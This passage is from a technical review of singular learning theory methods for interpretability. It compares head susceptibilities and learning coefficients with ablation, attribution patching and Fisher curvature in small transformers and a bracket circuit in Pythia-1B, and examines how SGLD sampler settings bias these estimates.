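To rule out noise, researchers could run the sampler twice with different random seeds, remove the shared response from both sets of results, and check whether a head's remaining susceptibilities agree across the two runs. If they do, researchers could select tokens with strongly negative susceptibilities but small ablation effects, and compare them with tokens that have equally small ablation effects and average susceptibilities. They could then try other interventions on both groups, such as ablating the head together with its likely backups. If these harm the model's predictions more on the selected tokens, the susceptibilities contained causal information that the single ablation missed. If no intervention on the head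 distinguishes the two groups, susceptibilities probably miss its role.

The retraining experiment by Wang and Murfet is the best existing evidence that susceptibilities contain information about a mechanism. However, they selected the tokens with a component computed from all sixteen heads together, so the experiment does not show that one head's susceptibilities describe that head's role.

### Attribution patching

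Activation patching is a close relative of zero ablation. Instead of setting a component's activation to zero, researchers replace it with the component's activation on another input and measure the change in the output. Let a be the original activation, a + δ the replacement, and M the output being measured, such as the log-probability of the correct token. The exact effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

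Measuring this separately for every component is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates it from the gradient:

Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ.

According to *AtP* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component on a given pair of inputs.

Attribution patching assumes that the output changes linearly between the two activations. Suppose the output is M(a) = 2a − a²/2, and the patch moves a from 0 to 2. The gradient at 0 is 2, so attribution patching predicts a change of 4, but the true change is 2. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found similar errors in real networks. Attribution scores explained 27% of the variance in exact effects on connections between components, and on average they were about twice as large as those effects.

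In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) add the next term of the expansion, ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. In the example this term is −2, and adding it makes the estimate exact. They found that most of the error comes from nonlinearities in later parts of the network, and that the curvature at the component itself is nearly useless for predicting the error. On Llama-3.1-8B, applying the correction in five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

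Attribution patching's errors can also be very uneven. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components of GPT-2 account for 80% of the total error. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which covers models from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70m, reports that attribution scores at the end of training correlated negatively with the exact effects. Attribution patching is therefore a doubtful standard for the small transformer unless researchers check it against exact patches.

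No published study appears to compare attribution patching with susceptibilities. The worked example gives a reason to expect weak agreement, because attribution patching uses a first derivative that has little effect on a susceptibility near a minimum. The correction term ½δᵀHδ depends on curvature, so it may be more closely related to susceptibilities. A comparison should include the exact effect, the gradient estimate and the corrected estimate to see which of them susceptibilities resemble.

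### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

The November 2026 study by Ji and colleagues is the most thorough comparison between the geometry of a language model and the effects of interventions. It examines learning coefficients and curvature. It cites susceptibilities as related work but does not measure them.

They gave Pythia-1B strings of nested brackets of up to four types, such as "( [ ] { } )", and scored its predictions wherever a closing bracket came next. The final model's top prediction was correct at 59.5% of these positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal there. Among the four closing brackets alone, the model ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

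The model has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. Ji and colleagues identified the circuit by ablating components, then restoring them one at a time until the model recovered 80% of its original preference for the correct bracket. They assigned roles using attention patterns and further interventions, and did not use any geometry. The resulting circuit has 26 components in five stages.

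| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | All eight heads and the MLP of layer 0 |
| Keep track of open brackets | MLPs of layers 1 to 5 and three heads |
| Find the type of the last open bracket | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Convert the type into a closing bracket | MLP of layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | MLPs of layers 13 to 15 |

They tested this account on new strings. In the second stage, they removed the 24 directions that encode the open brackets, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random sets of 24 directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is much stronger evidence for a mechanism than the ablation labels provide in the small transformer. The account is still incomplete, because the directions they identified preserve only about 76% of the model's preference for the correct bracket.

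### How far the usual sampler moves the weights

Before measuring geometry, Ji and colleagues examined the draws SGLD produces in this model. They used standard settings, with γ = 100 and 160 steps, on five components and the whole model at four checkpoints. The weights ended about three times their typical size away from where they started at the smaller of two step sizes, and about seven times at the larger. No run ended in the region where the model's predictions stayed approximately the same.

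The noise alone explains most of this. With a step size of 10⁻⁵, each step adds noise of variance 10⁻⁵ to every weight, so after 160 steps the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 0.04, which is large compared with the weights. The loss gradient, although much weaker than the noise, trained the model on the sampled data. The average loss therefore fell below its starting value, and the estimated learning coefficient was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases.

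A stronger Gaussian term does not solve the problem. Keeping each weight within about 5% of its typical size requires γ of about 700,000. At that strength, the draws depend almost entirely on the Gaussian rather than on the model's loss.

These figures do not apply directly to the small transformer, where γ = 300 limits the displacement to about 0.06 per weight. Dividing 0.06 by the typical size of the small model's weights would show whether its draws have the same problem. For large models, the finding casts doubt on any learning coefficient or susceptibility reported without a check on how far the sampler moved.

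### Three measures of curvature

Ji and colleagues instead measured what happens close to the trained weights. Their loss is the average divergence between the predictions of the original checkpoint and those of the altered model. This loss is zero at the checkpoint, so every checkpoint is a true minimum, even one from the middle of training. The Hessian of this loss with respect to one component's weights is the component's Fisher information matrix. Its eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, … are the curvatures in different directions.

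The **Fisher trace** is half the sum of these curvatures. It measures how much the predictions change on average when the component's weights move slightly in random directions, each in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix.

The **gain Fisher** is the curvature of the loss in a single direction. If a component's output is multiplied by 1 + g, the gain Fisher is the second derivative of the loss with respect to g at g = 0. Ablation sets g = −1, so the gain Fisher describes the loss's curvature at the start of the same intervention.

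The **large-temperature count** is the learning-coefficient estimate for a quadratic loss at nβ/γ = 10⁶. It is the sum of ½ · nβμ_i/(nβμ_i + γ) over all directions, where μ_i is the curvature in direction i. The name refers to a large inverse temperature. Each direction with curvature well above 10⁻⁶ adds about one half, however steep it is.

Suppose a component has three directions with curvatures 4, 0.01 and 0, and that scaling its output moves it along the second.

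| Curvatures | Fisher trace | Gain Fisher | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0.01, 0 | 2.005 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 8, 0.01, 0 | 4.005 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 4, 0.02, 0 | 2.010 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| 4, 0.01, 0.001 | 2.0055 | 0.01 | 1.5 |

The steepest direction dominates the trace, while the count changes only when a previously free direction becomes constrained.

### Whether curvature follows the effects of ablation

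The researchers computed these quantities for all 144 components at 154 checkpoints. For each component, they then measured the rank correlation between changes in curvature from one checkpoint to the next and changes in the effect of ablating it, controlling for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The table gives medians over components.

| Measure | Component's own ablation effect | Median ablation effect of all components | Own effect, circuit components only |
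|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Count | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Most of the 0.51 correlation between the Fisher trace and the ablation effect reflects a trend that the whole model shares, because a component's trace follows the typical ablation effect in the model almost as well as it follows the component's own. The correlation falls to 0.07 when the gain Fisher is added to the controls.

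The gain Fisher is specific to its component and closely follows the ablation effect. The correlation is 0.98 when comparing values at each checkpoint instead of changes, so the effect of a full ablation is largely predictable from that of a very small one. This is partly expected, since both quantities describe scaling the same output, the gain Fisher by a small amount and ablation to zero.

The count is also fairly specific, but it works best outside the circuit. Its correlation is 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit and only 0.09 for the 26 in it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important mainly by having a stronger effect in directions that are already constrained. Neither the count nor the learning coefficient it approximates can measure this.

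A component's curvature can change even when its own weights don't. For 33 components, the researchers built hybrid models from the weights of two checkpoints to find out where changes in the Fisher trace came from. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, earlier parts of the network for 35%, and the remaining parts, mostly later layers, for 44%. A change in a head's susceptibility during training could also come from other parts of the network.

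At the end of training, the researchers also estimated learning coefficients with a sampler that kept the draws close to the checkpoint. The estimates ranked the 144 components much as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets the correlation was only 0.16, and among the heads alone it was −0.18. The natural text supplied 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and nobody had identified the circuit on such text. Despite these limitations, the result is a reason not to assume that agreement on an artificial task extends to ordinary language.

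The agreement also depends on the units used to measure distance between weights, and changing them can matter as much as changing the kind of measurement. In these estimates, each weight moved in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. When every weight instead received noise of the same size, as in ordinary SGLD but much smaller, the correlations rose to 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text.

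Finally, ablating heads one at a time can greatly underestimate their joint effect. At step 32,000, ablating all eight layer-0 heads together lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, while the eight separate effects added up to only 0.08. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces followed the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not the joint effect (0.03). The susceptibility studies also measure one head at a time, so they may miss the same kind of redundancy.

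### A curvature baseline for susceptibilities

Singular learning theory is meant to provide information that curvature alone does not, but in Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found almost none of it close to the trained weights. At nβ/γ = 10,000, higher-order terms typically accounted for 0.03% of the learning-coefficient estimate. Estimates from SGLD draws that moved far from those weights did track the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last open bracket, which no local measure did. The correlation was 0.46 for overall levels, but only 0.02 for changes from one checkpoint to the next.

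Susceptibilities could behave differently, because they depend on the loss on individual tokens as well as the average loss, but they still need the same control. The second-order formula for a head's susceptibility provides one, since it uses only the Hessians of the two losses and requires no sampling. Researchers could compute it for a few thousand tokens in the small transformer, build a response matrix, and check whether the matrix's second component separates the induction circuit from the other heads. For susceptibilities estimated by sampling, they should use an ordinary covariance, so that the token profile shared by all heads in the published estimator does not affect the comparison.

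If the formula separates the heads as well as the sampled susceptibilities do, curvature explains the known result, and sampling takes more computation without adding information about the circuit. If only the sampled susceptibilities separate them, the difference must come from gradients, higher derivatives or sampling errors. Replacing the average loss with the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, in both the observable and the local posterior, would help distinguish these causes, because the checkpoint would then be an exact minimum with zero gradient.

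Building on the gain Fisher, researchers could add a second baseline that is closer to ablation. They would scale a head's output slightly up and down and record the slope and curvature of each token's loss. If the slope and curvature predict the effect of ablation on single tokens but susceptibilities do not, the weak correlation that Baker and colleagues found probably arises because a susceptibility combines thousands of directions in a head's weights, only one of which scales the head's output.

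## How far the results depend on the sampler

Learning coefficients, susceptibilities and BIFs are all averages over weights that a sampler draws, and researchers have to choose the sampler's settings. The inverse temperature nβ and the strength γ of the Gaussian localization term determine the target distribution. The step size, batch size, and length and number of chains affect only how closely the draws match that distribution.

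### Temperature and localization

Changing nβ or γ changes the quantity itself, so even a perfect sampler would then give a different answer. Suppose a head has two directions, in which the average loss has curvatures 1 and 100 and a token's loss has curvatures 2 and 99. With nβ = 30, the second-order formula for the susceptibility gives:

| γ | Susceptibility |
|---|---|
| 30 | −1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 300 | 0 |
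| 3,000 | +1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

All three values are correct. The formula puts most weight on directions whose curvature is near γ/nβ, so a weak Gaussian term puts more weight on the first direction and a strong one puts more on the second.

Kreer and colleagues describe nβ as controlling how finely the sampler resolves the loss, and they treat nβ and γ as part of the definition of the local posterior. *Interpreting Complexity*, a forum post about a small transformer trained on modular addition and multiplication, reports that sampling at different temperatures reveals qualitatively different structure.

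A learning coefficient has a limiting value that the sampler can be used to estimate. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes how a larger nβ keeps the draws closer to the minimum and lowers the bias but makes the estimate noisier, while a very small nβ may let the sampler escape to another minimum. A susceptibility has no such limiting value, because each choice of nβ and γ defines a different susceptibility. Baker and colleagues report results for a single choice and write that the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities "remains poorly understood".

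### Step size and chain length

The effect of the step size ε is easy to calculate for one direction with curvature a. Let P = nβa + γ. Each SGLD step multiplies the weight's displacement by 1 − εP/2 and adds noise of variance ε. Successive draws therefore have a correlation of 1 − εP/2, and their variance settles at

1/[P(1 − εP/4)]

instead of the correct 1/P. At Baker and colleagues' settings (ε = 0.001, nβ = 30, γ = 300), this gives:

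| Curvature | Correlation of successive draws | Sampled variance ÷ correct variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| 100 | −0.65 | 5.7 |
| 130 | None (the chain diverges) | Infinite |

Taking more draws does not remove this error, which is also uneven across directions. A direction's contribution to a susceptibility depends on the square of the variance, so a direction of curvature 100 would count 33 times too much, but a flat one would hardly change. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also predicts that the SGLD estimate of a learning coefficient keeps a bias that depends on the step size, however much data there is.

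Very small steps cause the opposite problem, because the sampler barely moves. In a flat direction, a chain needs roughly 2/(εγ) steps before its position no longer depends much on where it started.

| Experiment | ε | γ | Steps to forget the start | Draws per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, single tokens | 10⁻³ | 300 | 7 | 100 |
| Kreer and colleagues, image classifier | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 20 | 100 |
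| Kreer and colleagues, fine-tuned Pythia-14M | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 50,000 | 20 | 300 |
| Kreer and colleagues, related words | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 7,000 | 360 | 1,000 |
| Kreer and colleagues, speed test | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 300 | 1,300 | 500 |
| Ji and colleagues, one head of Pythia-1B | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.012 | 6.7 million | 160 |

These figures assume plain SGLD. Kreer and colleagues recommend a version that adjusts the step size for each weight, which would change their rows.

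In the last row, the Gaussian term has almost no effect because it would allow each weight to move by about 9, while the noise from 160 steps moves it by only about 0.06. The step size and chain length determine how far the weights move, so the results depend on both. Ji and colleagues therefore treat such results as responses to a perturbation of limited length, not as averages over a posterior.

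Running more chains reduces noise, and disagreement between chains suggests that the estimates are unreliable. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are reliable, because every chain starts from the same checkpoint and all of them may have stayed close to it.

### Noise and the small components

For single tokens, Baker and colleagues used four chains of 100 draws, which gives 400 values of each loss. If two losses are unrelated, their measured correlation over N independent draws has a standard error of about 1/√N, which is 0.05 if all 400 draws are independent. If only one draw in ten is effectively independent, N is 40 and the standard error is 0.16. The true standard error is probably between these values. For two losses that both follow a flat direction, a correlation of 0.85 between successive draws means that about one draw in six is effectively independent, which gives a standard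 error of 0.12.

These errors do not average out over the 260,000 tokens, because all of a head's susceptibilities come from the same draws. If a head's excess loss happens to be high in the draws where the model predicts induction patterns badly, every induction pattern gets too negative a value for that head, and the error looks like real structure.

The sampler matters because circuit recovery depends on small principal components. In layer 1, the components after the first together account for 0.86% of the variance. If all of this were sampling noise, independent between heads, the noise in a head's standardised values would have a standard deviation of about 0.10. The effect that identifies the circuit is about the same size, since a token one standard deviation from average on the second component shifts an induction head's standardised value by about 0.11.

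Still, noise alone is an unlikely source of the second component. Spread evenly over the seven components after the first, it would give each of them the share in the last column:

| Layer | Second component | Third component | Expected from even noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.83% | 0.73% | 0.67% |
| 1 | 0.39% | 0.11% | 0.12% |

The second component is about three times as large in both layers as it would be if it were evenly spread noise. Real noise would be less even because many tokens share the same errors, but if each head's errors amounted to only 50 independent numbers, the largest noise component would still be only about twice the average. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 also had separate sampling runs, so to produce the second component, chance would have to push both in the same direction on the same tokens. The third component, which Baker and colleagues link to bracket matching, is no larger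 than noise could produce.

The ten repetitions with new tokens don't show how far the results depend on the sampler. They reused the same chains, so the loadings would look stable even if they came entirely from noise in those chains. The three extra training runs are a better check, because each network needed its own sampling and noise is unlikely to pick out the right heads in all four networks. But all four analyses used the same kind of sampler, so a bias that depends on the step size could affect them all in the same way. The extra runs also give no error bar for any one network, because both the network and the chains change from run to run.

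A direct test would need little or no new sampling. Researchers could build one response matrix from two of the chains and another from the other two, then compare the second components.

### A benchmark with known answers

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested samplers on problems where the correct learning coefficient is known, because the usual proofs that SGLD converges do not cover networks such as deep linear networks. The proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance from the minimum. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the condition fails for two or more layers.

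On the loss w⁴, a chain can diverge. The gradient is 4w³, so without noise each step subtracts 2εw³ from w. With ε = 0.01, a chain at w = 11 jumps to about −16, then to about 61, and keeps moving farther from zero.

Hitchcock and Hoogland generated deep linear networks at two kinds of points, both of which fit the task perfectly. The "special" points are the most degenerate and have the lowest possible learning coefficient. Their networks had about 100,000 to 100 million weights. The "generic" points are arbitrary perfect solutions and usually less degenerate, and computing their exact coefficients was feasible only for networks of up to about 10,000 weights. Lau and colleagues had compared their estimates with the lowest possible coefficient for each network, which can be below the true value at a particular point.

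For each estimate, Hitchcock and Hoogland ran one chain of 50,000 steps and discarded the first 90%. They compared five samplers.

| Sampler | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Uses the same step size for every weight | Accurate at some step sizes, but many runs diverge there |
| RMSPropSGLD | Takes smaller steps for weights with large recent gradients | Accurate over a wide range; fails visibly when steps are too large |
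| AdamSGLD | Also averages the gradient over recent steps | Similar accuracy, but gets worse gradually, with little warning |
| SGHMC | Gives the weights momentum and friction | Among the best on the smallest networks |
| SGNHT | Adjusts the friction as it runs | Among the best on the smallest networks |

The two samplers that adapt their step sizes were also better at ranking networks by learning coefficient, and in most applications the ranking matters more than the exact values. Their advantage was clearest at 10 million weights, narrower at 100 million and doubtful at 100,000. However, they consistently overestimated the coefficient at generic points, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic points but underestimated the coefficient at special ones. The size of the bias therefore depends on the geometry that the estimate is supposed to measure.

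The benchmark on deep linear networks is good evidence that samplers can recover real local information even without a proof that they converge, but it does not apply directly to susceptibilities. The benchmark checks an average loss, and a sampler could get that right while getting the covariance of two losses wrong. Its chains were also hundreds of times longer than those used for the per-token susceptibilities. Finally, deep linear networks lack some kinds of degeneracy, such as that of the loss w₁²w₂⁴, whose learning coefficient is lower than one would estimate by counting constrained directions.

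Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated the learning coefficient of one attention head in a four-layer transformer throughout training. They used four step sizes, including the 0.001 that Baker and colleagues used. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves across step sizes, but SGLD did not. No exact value exists for this head, so the experiment cannot show which sampler is more accurate. SGLD's inconsistency is still a concern for the main circuit result, because Baker and colleagues used plain SGLD, which can return plausible but wrong values with no sign of error.

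### Sweeps over the settings for Bayesian influence

Kreer and colleagues are the only group here to report how a measure's performance changes over a large grid of settings. On the image classifier, they tried 40 combinations: four values of nβ from 100 to 3,000, five values of γ from 1,000 to 100,000, and a burn-in of 0 or 100 steps. (The burn-in is the start of the chain, which researchers discard.) For each combination, they measured how well the BIF predicted the results of retraining.

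With the burn-in, the scores were stable as long as the loss levelled off during sampling. Some combinations of sampler settings diverged and gave no score. The score is a rank correlation, so it would not change if every influence became ten times larger. The stable scores therefore show that the ordering of the predictions is stable, but not that the sizes of the influences are.

On Pythia-14M, where the BIF did worse than simple gradient similarity, the score varied strongly with the settings. Kreer and colleagues write that researchers do not yet understand well how nβ, γ and the step size interact in language models.

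### Sampling work in 2026

Several later studies use more careful sampling. *Towards Spectroscopy* and the reward-model study by Wang, Donoway and Murfet both use SGLD with a separate step size for each weight. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026), which applies susceptibilities to Turing machines instead of neural networks, uses four chains of 3,000 draws after a burn-in of 500, and computes the full gradient at every step, which removes the noise from small batches. Even if only one draw in ten were independent, that many draws would reduce the standard error of a correlation near zero to 0.03.

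In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, the researchers searched for one combination of sampler settings that sampled stably at selected checkpoints, then inspected the loss during sampling at every checkpoint. This is a sensible approach, and safer than keeping whichever settings produce an interpretable result. They leave open how robust their procedure is.

Theory has advanced more slowly. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives a method for computing exact learning coefficients in models with two parameters. These models are tiny, but they could include the kinds of degeneracy that deep linear networks lack. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that SGLD with very small steps drifts along the set of perfect solutions towards the more singular ones,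 with a pull that grows sharply as it approaches them. Samples from a long chain with a weak Gaussian term could therefore reflect a more degenerate solution near the checkpoint instead of the checkpoint itself.

### Whether a biased sampler can still be useful

Defenders of these measures can reply that a sampler need not be exact. If it disturbs the weights consistently, it could separate heads or rank training examples correctly even if its draws do not follow the local posterior.

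Some evidence supports this. In the benchmark, the adaptive samplers began to rank networks well at step sizes too small to give accurate values. Wang and Murfet's retraining experiment provides stronger support. They used sampled susceptibilities to choose token weights, and the induction circuit then changed in the direction they had predicted. The evidence from Pythia-1B is mixed, because estimates from draws far from the trained weights tracked only the broad outline of one ability's growth.

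To make the reply convincing for the small transformer, researchers would need to show that the second component stays the same with new chains, with half the step size and with chains several times longer. They would also need to run the control suggested earlier for the token clusters, which uses Gaussian noise that raises the average loss by the same amount. If the noise separated the heads equally well, sampling from the posterior would be unnecessary.

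The proof that a covariance equals the response to a small change in the data holds only for draws from the posterior. If the draws come from some other distribution, the covariance may still be a useful score, but there is no guarantee that it predicts how the posterior would respond to new data or that it is still linked to the learning coefficient.
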